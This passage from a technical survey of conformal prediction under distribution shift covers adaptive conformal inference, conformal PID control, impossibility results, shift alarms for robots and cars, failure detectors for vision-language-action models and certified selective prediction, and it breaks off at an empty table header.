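Developers have since applied ACI to data about AI agents. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for limiting the cost and carbon emissions of agents, calibrated cost predictions on short conversations and then applied them to long ones. A fixed threshold gave 98.8% coverage instead of the target of 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. ACI with γ = 0.02 brought coverage to 90.0%. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), ACI's intervals for agents' evaluation scores widened by 35% within six hours of a new release of Windsurf, a coding agent, and settled over 48 hours. In quiet periods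 they were 8% wider than split conformal intervals.

### Control theory and several step sizes

ACI moves a level, and a small change in a level near zero can mean a huge change in the set. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani move the threshold itself:

threshold(t+1) = threshold(t) + η · (miss(t) − α).

If η is 10 centimetres and α = 0.1, a miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius of a pedestrian's disc and a hit subtracts 1 centimetre. Three misses in a row enlarge an 80-centimetre disc to 107 centimetres, whereas ACI with γ = 0.05 would return the whole city. The average miss rate still converges to α if the errors are bounded, but more slowly. With errors of at most 5 metres, the bound on the excess over α is 51/T instead of 3/T.

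Conformal PID control, named after the controllers that hold a boiler at a set temperature, adds two corrections from control engineering. One depends on the total excess of misses so far and becomes infinite if that total grows too large, which restores the guarantee for unbounded errors. The other is a second model, the "scorecaster", which forecasts the next threshold from patterns in past errors, such as a daily cycle.

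| Task and coverage target | Method | Coverage | Median width | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, simple model, 90% | ACI | 89.9% | 0.406 | infinite |
| | Conformal PID | 90.0% | 0.178 | 0.177 |
| Electricity demand, neural network, 90% | ACI | 89.9% | 0.426 | infinite |
| | Conformal PID | 90.1% | 0.175 | 0.174 |
| COVID-19 deaths in California, 80% | Official forecast | 82% | 512 | 625 |
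| | Conformal PID | 86% | 688 | 858 |

The electricity figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, so ACI's median interval spans two-fifths of the range. At least one ACI interval in 20 was infinite. The PID intervals were less than half as wide at the same coverage, largely because the errors followed a daily pattern that the scorecaster could learn. The team warns that gains this large require an imperfect forecaster, and that a scorecaster with no pattern to learn can make the sets more erratic. The threshold update also helped without a scorecaster. On Amazon's share price, with the simplest forecaster and the default step sizes, its intervals had an average width of 28.4, compared with 44.9 for capped ACI, and both methods had 89.8% coverage.

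Choosing the step size remains difficult because the best value depends on how fast the world will change. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and give more weight to the copies that did best recently. They prove a bound that holds for every stretch of a chosen length, such as 500 steps, and depends on how far the ideal level moves within that stretch. In a simulation with abrupt changes, an earlier method that weighs all past steps equally was slow to adjust, keeping a large step size long after the changes had become small. The new method introduces a small bias in the long-run miss rate, which Gibbs and Candès consider unimportant in practice.

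*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to stretches of every length at once. Its algorithm starts a new copy at each step and gives it a limited lifetime. The newest copies can react quickly to a sudden shift, as explained in *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), a paper on a software package for these methods. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how the lifetimes are set. Each is proportional to the largest power of two that divides the step number. If the multiplier is 8, a copy that starts at step 12 lasts 32 steps and one that starts at step 16 lasts 128. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of time. Over any k steps, the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by an amount roughly proportional to √k. The excess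 per step therefore shrinks as 1/√k, so the guarantee is weak for the first few steps after a change.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) aims for good coverage at each point in time, not only on average over the long run. It compares coverage across blocks of recent steps to detect when an old threshold is out of date. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much extra error the long-run requirement causes. Roboticists have used ACI inside safety systems, as in *When World Models Lie* (2026) and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026).

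### An average that a useless rule can meet

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a cheat that achieves 90% coverage on any data without using the input. The rule returns every possible answer nine times in ten and the empty set once, so it gives a planner no information.

ACI doesn't follow this rule, but it can drift towards it, as the infinite electricity intervals suggest. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the threshold update has a similar flaw even when the data distribution never changes. With a fixed step size, it returns both sets with 0% coverage and sets with 100% coverage infinitely often, because a long enough run of hits or misses eventually pushes the threshold to one end or the other.

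Their remedy is to shrink the steps over time, a little faster than 1/√t. On stable data the threshold then converges to the right value, so each set has close to 90% coverage. On arbitrary data the long-run average coverage still converges to 90%. But small steps make the threshold slow to respond to a late shift. The developer can reset the steps to a larger size when coverage starts to drop, and the average still converges if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too quickly.

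The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues must instead reach the target average separately for each threshold it uses, and within each group of inputs that the developer names, such as day and night. The cheating rule fails this test because its empty sets never cover anything. Each of these averages uses only part of the data, so for a threshold and group that occur together n times, the error is on the order of 1/√n, or about ten percentage points after 100 occurrences. Gibbs and Candès also found that this algorithm adapted poorly to changing data in their simulations, because it relies on the whole history. Their own method tracked the ideal level closely, which they offer as evidence that it does not reach its average by letting opposite errors cancel.

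### Fang's impossibility result

A record of hits and misses also depends partly on luck, since a set with a 40% chance of missing will usually hit. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) therefore studies the true miss rate, the probability that a set misses given everything known when the agent issues it. Ideally, this rate would stay at or below α at every step, with probability at least 1−δ. Fang proves that no method with bounded sets can achieve this under unknown shifts.

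The proof compares two worlds that are identical until some step. Because the agent's next set is bounded, it almost certainly lies within some distance K of zero. In the second world, the next answer comes from a normal distribution centred far beyond K. The agent has seen the same data in both worlds, so it issues the same set, which almost certainly misses the answer in the second. Only a set of all numbers would be sure to contain the answer in both worlds.

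Physical limits can avoid this problem. A disc with a radius of 15 metres, for example, would contain any runner's position one second later. But this relies on an assumption about the shift, and a disc that large is of little use to a planner.

The average of the true miss rates is easier to control, because one failure at step t raises it by at most 1/t. ACI comes close but can exceed α for two reasons: it may run up to (α + γ)/γ misses over its allowance, and the misses that happened may understate the true rates. Fang's method corrects for both:

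1. Count the misses so far and add a margin for luck. The margin comes from a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at every step at once with probability at least 1−δ. It remains valid under any shift because, at each step, the expected value of miss(t) equals the true miss rate. The total is the certified sum.
2. Set the next level to α + γ · (αt − certified sum − B). ACI uses the same formula with the plain count of misses and B = 0.
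3. Choose the buffer B to be at least α/γ − α + c, where c is the most that the certified sum can grow in one step.
4. Whenever the level is 0 or below, return every possible answer.

If the level at step t is positive, the formula implies that the certified sum so far is less than αt − c, so even a miss leaves it below αt. If the level isn't positive, the set contains everything and the certified sum stays the same. The certified sum therefore never exceeds αt, and with probability at least 1−δ, neither does the sum of the true miss rates. The guarantee holds whenever the operator checks the average, including right after a bad run.

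Any method that provides the guarantee must almost always return full sets before step 1/α, because a single certain miss that early would push the average error rate above α. With α = 0.1, this covers the first nine steps. Fang's method returns full sets for longer. With δ = 0.05 and the margin that gave the narrowest sets, c is about 15.5, so at least the first 154 sets are full.

Fang ran 500 simulations of 10,000 steps with α = δ = 0.05. All the answers were 2 higher between steps 4,000 and 7,000. After step 7,000, the effect of one input reversed and the noise tripled. The split conformal method in the table recalibrates on recent data but keeps its level at 0.05. The last two columns give figures for the three phases in order.

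| Method | Highest running average of the true miss rate (median) | Full sets | Median width of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 7.9% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3.93, 5.58, 13.16 |
| ACI | 5.9% | 0%, 2%, 2% | 3.94, 6.04, 14.75 |
| Fang's method | 3.9% | 16%, 3%, 3% | 4.21, 6.20, 15.07 |

Fang's running average stayed below 5% in all 500 runs, while ACI's exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run. After the first phase, Fang's sets were only 2% to 3% wider than ACI's. The simulations used a simple linear model, but the theorem doesn't require one.

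A guarantee on the average error over the whole history still allows many errors in a short period. Fang also controls the average over recent steps, but the prediction sets are useful only when the window keeps growing. With a window that covers the latest half of the history, 46% of the sets in the first phase contained every possible outcome, and 7% to 9% did later. With a fixed window of 500 steps, the figure was 96%. Such a window allows only 25 misses, while the margin needed to account for chance keeps growing with the length of the record.

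None of this rules out the cheating rule, which repeats a cycle of nine full sets and one empty set and so keeps the running average of the true miss rate at or below 10% at all times. Fang does show that the certified average stays close to α, so the method can't return full sets forever, but no theorem here guarantees that the sets are informative at each step.

### Misses just after a shift

Misses tend to cluster because the sets are too small until the agent has seen enough of them fail. Fang shows that in any stretch of k steps, ACI has fewer than αk + (1 + γ(1+α))/γ misses. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that allows up to 31 misses in 100 steps. With γ = 0.005, the bound exceeds 100, so it allows a miss at every step. These are worst cases, in which a long run of hits has raised the level to about 1 just before the shift. But even a short cluster matters for a car, because it can lead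 to a collision that later cautious forecasts can't undo.

Defenders of online correction can reply that Fang's theorem applies to every method. Any method with informative sets risks a first miss after an unforeseen shift, unless some assumption about the shift holds. A method can still recover quickly or prepare for shifts that follow a pattern. In the winter of 2020–21, the official COVID-19 forecasts for California missed 8 times in 10 weeks. Conformal PID control missed 3 times, because its scorecaster had learned from errors in other states.

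A developer can also start with larger sets. If ACI's level starts at a value a instead of α, then by the same sum the excess is less than (a + γ)/γ misses. In the earlier worst-case example, a KL radius of 0.05 required a source miss rate of 3.1%. Starting at 3.1% with γ = 0.05 lowers the bound on the excess from 3 misses to 1.6, and the level then rises if the labels show that the caution was unnecessary. This protects only against a shift near the start, because the level will have risen after a long calm period.

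### Late and missing labels

Every method in this section needs labels from the target, and Gibbs and Candès list labels that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. If a car makes ten forecasts a second and each takes a second to check, about ten misses can occur before the first one lowers the level. The California forecasts were for four weeks ahead, so their labels arrived four weeks late. The correction still helped because the wave of deaths lasted longer than the delay.

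Some labels arrive late or never. A car that steers around a dark shape may never receive a label for it, and a language-model agent that deletes a file may not be told for months that somebody needed it. If the system treats a missing label as a correct prediction, the level rises and the sets shrink while the errors go unnoticed. If it updates only when a label arrives, the bound applies only to the labelled steps, which may be the easy ones. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) develops a method for partial feedback against an adversary that can react to the agent's past actions.

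An operator can avoid the bias by having people check a random sample of the predictions. The checked steps then represent the rest, so ACI can update on them alone. But T in the bound now counts only checked steps. If people check one prediction in 20, ACI with γ = 0.05 needs about 6,000 steps instead of 300, and a shift that lasts one night may end before the level has moved very far.

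## The view that the system should detect unfamiliar inputs and stop relying on the model

Unlike online correction, an alarm based on the inputs alone needs no labels and can go off before a prediction set first misses the true outcome. Many roboticists therefore argue that a model doesn't have to predict well everywhere, as long as the robot can detect when the model is unreliable and has a safe way to act without it. A delivery car could then rely on its forecasts to drive efficiently on ordinary streets and switch to cautious driving when the alarm goes off. This works only if the alarm goes off in the right cases and the fallback is safe.

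### A conformal alarm

Engineers can calibrate an alarm in almost the same way as a prediction set:

1. Choose a score that is large when an input looks unfamiliar, such as the disagreement among the members of an ensemble.
2. Compute it for N source inputs that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores and take the K-th smallest as the threshold.
4. In use, raise the alarm whenever a new input's score is above the threshold.

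If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the chance of a false alarm is at most (N+1−K)/(N+1), by the same ranking argument used for prediction sets. With N = 100 and K = 97, that is 4/101, or about 4%. This too is an average over calibration sets. With a single set of 100 inputs, there is a 26% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the binomial rule allows only one calibration input above the threshold instead of three.

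The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs. It sets no minimum for how many unfamiliar inputs trigger the alarm, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar inputs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the input, the guarantee would still hold, and the alarm would go off for 4% of all inputs, familiar or not. So passing the check is no evidence of safety unless the score responds to the shift.

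A change in the mix of familiar inputs is also hard to detect this way. In the earlier example, night images make up 10% of the source, and the prediction sets miss on 55% of them. An alarm that goes off for 4% of source images can flag at most 40% of the night images, even if it never flags a day image.

### A car that avoids everywhere a pedestrian could go

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents SODA-MPC, a system that combines such an alarm with a fallback. In model predictive control (MPC), a car plans a path, drives the first part of it and then plans again.

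Ten small neural networks forecast a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14. The score measures how widely the ten forecasts spread in the direction where they differ most. The team calibrated it with 100 data points, each from a different recorded walk, because points from the same walk are not independent. While the score stays below the threshold, the car avoids the networks' average predicted path. Above the threshold, it stops using the forecasts and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second, about as fast as an average person can sprint. After one second, these positions fill a disc nine metres across, which is wider than the simulated road.

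The team simulated 10 ordinary crossings and 10 attempts at insurance fraud, in which the pedestrian behaves normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs straight at the car. SODA-MPC had no collisions and got past the pedestrian in 60% of the ordinary crossings. A car that always relied on the networks got past in 70% of them but collided with the fraudster. A car that kept a conformal safety margin around each forecast also collided with the fraudster, because the margin came from data on ordinary pedestrians. A car that always avoided every position the pedestrian could reach never collided but consistently failed to reach its goal.

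The alarm went off in 12 of 270 checks on ordinary behaviour (4.4%) and in 210 of 230 checks after the pedestrian started to run (91%). All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change. Detection therefore took roughly half a second, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels five metres. A theorem supports the false-alarm rate, but the detection rate applies only to one kind of attack, which the team chose. The fallback also depends on the assumed top speed, so a fast cyclist could defeat it.

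Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the system checks often. A car that checks ten times a second with a 4% false-alarm rate would raise 24 false alarms a minute on average. Contreras and colleagues also tested the alarm with Trajectron++, a large forecasting model, and flagged a whole walk if any point in it exceeded the threshold. This caught 91.7% of the altered walks but also flagged 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary ones.

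### Evidence that adds up over time

A system can accumulate evidence of a shift over many inputs instead of judging each one separately. Vovk and others developed conformal test martingales for this purpose, and *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. Each new input gets a p-value, the share of scores at least as large as its own. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p after each input. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect a profit.

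The probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality (1939). If the operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the car checks.

Suppose the score is the darkness of an image, and the night images are the darkest tenth of the source. When the car starts to work only at night, every p-value is below about 0.1, so each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.4 to 1.5. Starting from 1, the wealth passes 100 after 12 to 14 images. A long period without shift would delay the alarm, because the wealth tends to shrink during it. After 100 ordinary images the wealth would typically be about 0.01, and the alarm would then take about 25 night images. Practical versions therefore hold back part of the wealth. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead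 adds up the growth since every possible starting time, but it guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least c inputs.

These calculations treat the images as independent, which consecutive video frames are not. Frames from a single dark tunnel could set off the alarm, so the images should come from separate streets or deliveries.

An ordinary martingale can also raise the alarm when a shift is harmless. If the car switched to working only by day, its prediction sets would miss the true label less often, but a bettor could still profit from the change in the images. Prinster and colleagues therefore run two martingales. An input martingale uses only the inputs, and when it grows large enough, the system starts to reweight the calibration data for covariate shift. An error martingale tests whether the new prediction errors fit the reweighted data, which requires labels.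 If only the input martingale has grown, reweighting is correcting for the shift. If both have grown, the inputs have probably moved too far from the source. If only the error martingale has grown, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

In a test on medical spending data, a shift in the inputs increased the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and its intervals became narrower. When the relation between inputs and labels was changed on three datasets, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 examples on average to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks the miss rate directly. The weighted martingale is therefore fast enough for gradual changes, such as a change of season, but much too slow for sudden ones, such as a pedestrian starting to run.

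### A hand-written switch and a learned response

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to act on a warning signal. In the simulation, a car drives on a highway with 50 others. A model forecasts how close the nearest car will be, and online conformal prediction turns the model's recent errors into an error margin.

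The switching rule adds this margin to the forecast danger. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the rule switches from a policy trained to drive fast and avoid collisions to one trained only to avoid collisions. The alternative is a single policy that receives the forecast and the margin as inputs and learns by trial and error how to use them.

All training was at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. The table shows the car's time before a collision in seconds, capped at 40, and, after the slash, its average speed in metres per second.

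| Policy | Speeds of 20–30 | Speeds of 20–40 | Speeds of 20–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 / 29.0 | 19.4 / 35.1 | 13.3 / 36.0 |
| Learned, with forecast only | 32.7 / 29.3 | 19.4 / 34.5 | 20.3 / 34.1 |
| Learned, with forecast and error margin | 32.2 / 29.4 | 25.0 / 32.1 | 20.1 / 34.0 |
| Hand-written switch | 38.7 / 24.2 | 37.8 / 23.9 | 34.9 / 25.3 |

The switch lasted much longer than the learned policies at unfamiliar speeds. But it also drove more slowly, even at familiar speeds, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the warning signal. Huang and colleagues therefore varied the threshold and compared the error margin with other signals, such as ensemble disagreement. At the same collision frequency, the switch drove faster with the error margin than with the other signals.

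The error margin helped the learned policy in the middle speed range but not in the widest one. The team suspects this is because training produced only small margins, so the policy never learned how to respond to large ones. An engineer who writes the rule by hand can specify a response to a margin that has never occurred.

### Failure alarms for robots that follow instructions

Later work applies conformal alarms to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers expect these models to take on new tasks, so novelty alone is a poor reason to stop. According to *SAFE* (2025), most leading models succeed in 30% to 60% of attempts at unseen tasks, and an alarm that treated every new task as a failure would also stop the attempts that would have succeeded.

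The SAFE detector is a small network trained on successful and failed attempts to predict failure from the robot model's internal features. Features from failed attempts at different tasks tend to lie in the same region, so the detector may also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. On unseen simulated tasks, it gave a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one in 78% of pairs, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

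SAFE uses a time-varying threshold calibrated on whole successful attempts. On familiar tasks, this limits the chance of a false alarm during an entire attempt, even with repeated checks. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises the alarm if either one does. Their false-alarm limits add up, so a 5% limit for each detector allows up to 10% for the pair.

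A detector can meet a limit on false alarms and still miss most failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires the detector to catch enough failures in time. Its calibration set includes failed attempts, each labelled with the time the failure became apparent. The method accepts a threshold only if there is 90% confidence that it keeps false alarms below a target and catches at least a chosen share of failures by the labelled time. If no threshold qualifies, the method does not certify one.

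On familiar tasks, every certified run met both targets. On unseen tasks, where the theorem doesn't apply, 40% to 86% of certified runs met the false-alarm target, depending on the target's value. With ordinary conformal thresholds, at most 21% of runs met it. The comparison may favor the new method because it left 4 to 7 of the 14 runs uncertified, perhaps the hardest ones, while the ordinary methods set a threshold for every run.

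An alarm's reliability also depends on how common failures are. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, and the detector catches 60% of the failures and raises false alarms on 20% of the successes. In 1,000 attempts, it raises 60 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so three in four alarms are false.

### A minimum share of answers

A system that refuses every input makes no errors but is useless. Selective prediction studies systems that answer some inputs and decline the rest. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines a guarantee that at most a share α of the system's answers are wrong and that it answers at least a share β of the target inputs.

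These two limits require different data. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate how often the system answers, because that depends only on the input. Checking whether an answer is right requires a label, which only the source data have, so the method reweights the source data under the covariate-shift assumption.

The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold, and the method tests a fixed list of thresholds. To check whether the error rate is at most α, the method gives each wrong answer 1−α points and each right answer −α points. The error rate is within the limit exactly when the total is zero or less. With α = 0.1, for example, 80 wrong answers out of 1,000 give 80 × 0.9 − 920 × 0.1 = −20 points.

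The method multiplies the points by estimated importance weights and calculates an upper confidence bound on their average. This bound must be below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights. The method also calculates a lower confidence bound on the share of target inputs that the system answers, which must be at least β. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it picks the one with the highest lower bound on this share. If none passes, it issues no certificate.

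Suppose a system could answer at most 70% of the target questions while keeping errors at 10%. An operator who requires it to answer 60% leaves a slack of ten percentage points. The amounts of labelled and unlabelled data needed both grow roughly as 1/slack². Requiring 65% therefore takes about four times as much data, and no amount of data is enough to certify 75%. In one family of simulations, the labelled data needed grew as the slack to the power −2.002, very close to the theoretical −2.

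Estimating the weights is the hard part. Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid method can reliably certify every feasible case, however much data it has. Their practical method therefore assumes that the weight is constant within each of several groups of inputs that the developer must define in advance.

In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued certificates in 583 settings with exact weights and in 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was false. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them its guarantee failed significantly more often than the permitted 5%. With estimated weights, the original method refused to certify in at least 575 settings where the guarantee was achievable, since it had certified them with exact weights.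 In one such setting, it needed 16,384 examples to certify every time with exact weights and about a million with estimated ones.

The team also tested a real shift, from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) to NewsQA (questions about news articles). They allowed at most 10% errors and required answers to at least 60% of the questions. The method issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 trials, half with the language model Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because the method is so cautious, this alone is weak evidence that the requirements couldn't be met, but the target labels later showed that Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek about 21%. The simpler method issued a certificate in 99.9% of the Llama trials, although about 28% of the answers were wrong.

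### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

A test of the inputs cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. Ngnie proves a related result in *CP-POL + PPI*: without assumptions about the structure of the data, a test based on features alone cannot recognise labels missing from the training and calibration data. For example, such a test cannot distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one with the same features. The software update that makes a copy command delete files also leaves the inputs unchanged, so a test of the inputs would miss it.

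Defenders of alarms can reply that many dangerous changes do alter the inputs, as the running pedestrian did. Ngnie also identifies structural conditions under which strong guarantees are possible. But the engineer still has to find a score that responds to the change. For example, the satellite encoders whose features hardly changed under artificial cloud would be a poor basis for an alarm. If a change does not alter the inputs, the system needs labels, such as those the error martingale uses, and may have to make mistakes before it can react.

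### Agents without a safe fallback

Many agents have no safe fallback. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their controller may be too cautious in crowded scenes, where the areas pedestrians could reach may soon cover the whole street. The highway car in the switching experiment couldn't drive slower than 20 metres per second, and it still crashed in some runs. A language-model agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the data unusable.

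A fallback can help even if it only makes the situation easier. Huang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot that estimates its position with a camera and slows down when it predicts that the estimate will fail. In most cases, the robot followed its path more accurately than a version without an error margin, but it usually took slightly longer. They ran each path only three times. Their theorem requires the fallback to be "eventually safe", meaning that after enough steps with a large error margin, the average miss rate falls below the target. The long-run miss rate then stays close to the target or below it, but the theorem puts no limit on collisions.

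Early alarms also leave more options. The detector from Podolinsky and colleagues predicts which type of failure is approaching, so a controller can, for example, correct a grasp that is about to miss. The team demonstrated such corrections in a few examples but did not measure how often they work. Other agents can ask a person for help, and developers can sometimes build a fallback into the task. For example, the database agent could work on a copy and leave the original in use until the move is complete, so it could stop at any point without damage.

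## Can the assumption about the shift be avoided or checked?

Most of the methods so far protect a car only if an assumption about the shift holds. Online correction needs no such assumption, but it controls only an average over time. A developer would prefer a guarantee that holds for each prediction under any shift or, failing that, a way to test the assumption before the car's first night delivery.

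### Coverage for every single input

Suppose the prediction sets contained the right answer at least 90% of the time for every individual image, not only on average. Coverage would then also be at least 90% on the target, because covariate shift changes only how often each image appears. The developer would not need weights, a radius or any target images.

Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that no method can guarantee this for every data distribution and still return informative sets. The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give in their textbook hides a rare exception in the data:

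1. Take any image x and any answer y, however absurd. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so treat the probability of x as zero.
2. Change the world slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε the camera records exactly the image x and the right answer is y.
3. In the changed world, x always comes with y. A method that covers every image must therefore include y in its set for x with probability at least 1−α.
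4. The chance that n calibration examples contain the exception is at most nε. Without it, the data look just as they would in the original world. The method must therefore include y in the original world too, with probability at least 1−α−nε.
5. This holds for every ε, however small, so the probability is at least 1−α.

With 1,000 examples, α = 0.1 and an exception that occurs once in a million images, the probability in step 4 is at least 89.9%. A set for a pedestrian's position would have to include any given point on Earth about 90% of the time. A random version of the earlier cheating rule, which gives the full set 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, does just as well. The result applies to every distribution in which inputs don't repeat. A method can't produce huge sets only in strange worlds, because its data don't show whether the world is strange.

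The proof does not apply if the inputs take only a few values, since the developer can then calibrate separately for each value. It also does not apply if we assume that similar images have similar label probabilities. A method can then approach the required coverage for each image as the data grow. But no finite sample can confirm this assumption, because the sample could miss the hidden exception.

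*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies a weaker guarantee, that coverage is at least 1−α in every subgroup containing at least a fraction g of the inputs. A crude method achieves this by calibrating for a miss rate of αg. Even if all the misses fall in one subgroup of share g, that subgroup's miss rate is αg/g = α. For α = 0.1 and g = 0.1, the prediction sets must have 99% coverage overall. If the model's errors follow the same normal distribution for every input, the resulting intervals are 57% wider than ordinary 90% intervals, and protecting subgroups as small as 1% makes them twice as wide as ordinary ones.

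Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee for every distribution can do substantially better than the crude one. Their result also matters for covariate shift, because moving to a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the source is a shift with weights of 10 and 0. No shift with weights up to 10 is harder than the worst shift of this kind. So if a developer knows only that no weight exceeds 10, dividing α by 10 is close to the best possible.

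### Groups that the developer chooses

Guarantees become practical when they cover chosen groups instead of all possible ones. If the groups don't overlap, a separate threshold for each is enough. If they overlap, Barber and colleagues give each input the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. Suppose the threshold for a pedestrian's position is 80 centimetres for all images, 95 for rain and 110 for night. A rainy night image then gets 110 centimetres.

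The list of groups can't be too rich. Barber and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For groups formed by cutting a space of d features in two with a flat boundary, the VC dimension is d+1. If the dimension is at least 2n+2, a guarantee that relies only on exchangeability is no better than the crude method. For an image network with 2,048 features, this rules out a useful guarantee covering all such groups when there are 1,023 labelled examples or fewer. If the dimension is far enough below gn to allow for logarithmic factors, the intervals come close to the best possible ones centred on the model's forecast.

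*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlapping groups without taking the largest threshold. It fits a threshold equal to a base value plus an amount for each group, such as 75 centimetres plus 30 for night and 10 for rain. Fitting the threshold by minimising the quantile loss that Joshi and colleagues used for covariate shift leaves a share α of the scores in each group above it. The method requires no assumptions about the data distribution or the overlap, and a randomised version gives exact coverage at any sample size.

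The approach also works with functions other than group membership. As Colombo notes, researchers use the following condition as an attainable substitute for coverage at every input:

source average of h(x) · (covered − (1−α)) = 0.

Here "covered" is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for night images and 0 for day images, the condition gives coverage of exactly 1−α at night. If h is an importance weight, the condition gives coverage of exactly 1−α in the corresponding target distribution. The choice of groups therefore determines which shifts the guarantee holds under. If a developer chooses day and night as the groups, the guarantee holds under any change in their proportions, but not if winter changes which night scenes occur.

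*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) guarantees overall coverage when only the frequencies of known groups change. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups that depend on both the input and the label, such as cyclists at night. This extends the guarantee to some joint shifts and to several possible targets at once, but the developer must still describe how the targets may differ from the source.

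Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that uses a measure of similarity instead of named groups. It picks a random point near the new image and gives more weight to calibration images near that point. Given the point, the new image comes from the source distribution reweighted towards it, which is a covariate shift with known weights, so coverage is at least 1−α on average over each neighbourhood. But a small neighbourhood may contain too few calibration images for a finite threshold, and a large one may mix easy scenes with hard ones.

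### Two targets that look the same

All these guarantees rely on labelled examples that are still valid in the target. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlabelled target images are not enough to check this in general, even when both they and the labelled source data are unlimited. The paper requires 90% coverage for each class separately, because a good average can hide repeated failures on a rare class.

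Their construction uses two targets with identical images. Suppose 5% of the images show cyclists in clear air, which the model recognises easily. Another 5% show blurred shapes in fog, which the model rates as very unlikely to be cyclists. None of these shapes is a cyclist in the first target, and all of them are in the second. The source data are the same in both cases, so a method without target labels must treat the foggy images the same way in both.

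In the second target, half of all cyclists are in fog. Even if the sets cover every cyclist in clear air, they must include the label "cyclist" on at least 80% of the foggy images to reach 90% coverage for cyclists, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. In the first target, these extra labels are useless. They add only 0.04 labels to the average set, but the car would have to allow for a cyclist at four out of five bushes in the fog.

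In general, let m be the share of images in the foggy region and θ the share of the class that lies there in the second target. The unnecessary labels increase the average set size by at least m(θ−α)/θ. This bound also holds for randomised methods.

The missing information here is which labels go with the target images, and more unlabelled images can't supply it. In the earlier impossibility result, the problem was that exact inputs never repeat within one distribution. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved impossibility theorems in 2010 for domain adaptation, which adapts a model trained on source data to a different target. Han and colleagues describe their result as consistent with those limits, though it concerns the size of prediction sets.

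Guarantees are still possible under covariate shift or label shift, because those assumptions exclude one of the two targets. Under covariate shift, for example, labelled source images of foggy shapes would show whether the shapes are cyclists. Work by Adam Klivans and colleagues from 2024 also gives learning guarantees when the source and target samples pass a test designed for the problem.

### When the average hides the worst class

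Han and colleagues also measured coverage under real and artificial shifts, with a target of 90%. In some tests, a classifier recognised people's actions from recordings of their movements. The other tests used images. The first number in each cell of the table is for a single threshold shared by all classes, and the second is for separate thresholds for each class. Both methods used only source labels.

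| Shift (number of classes) | Average coverage | Weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
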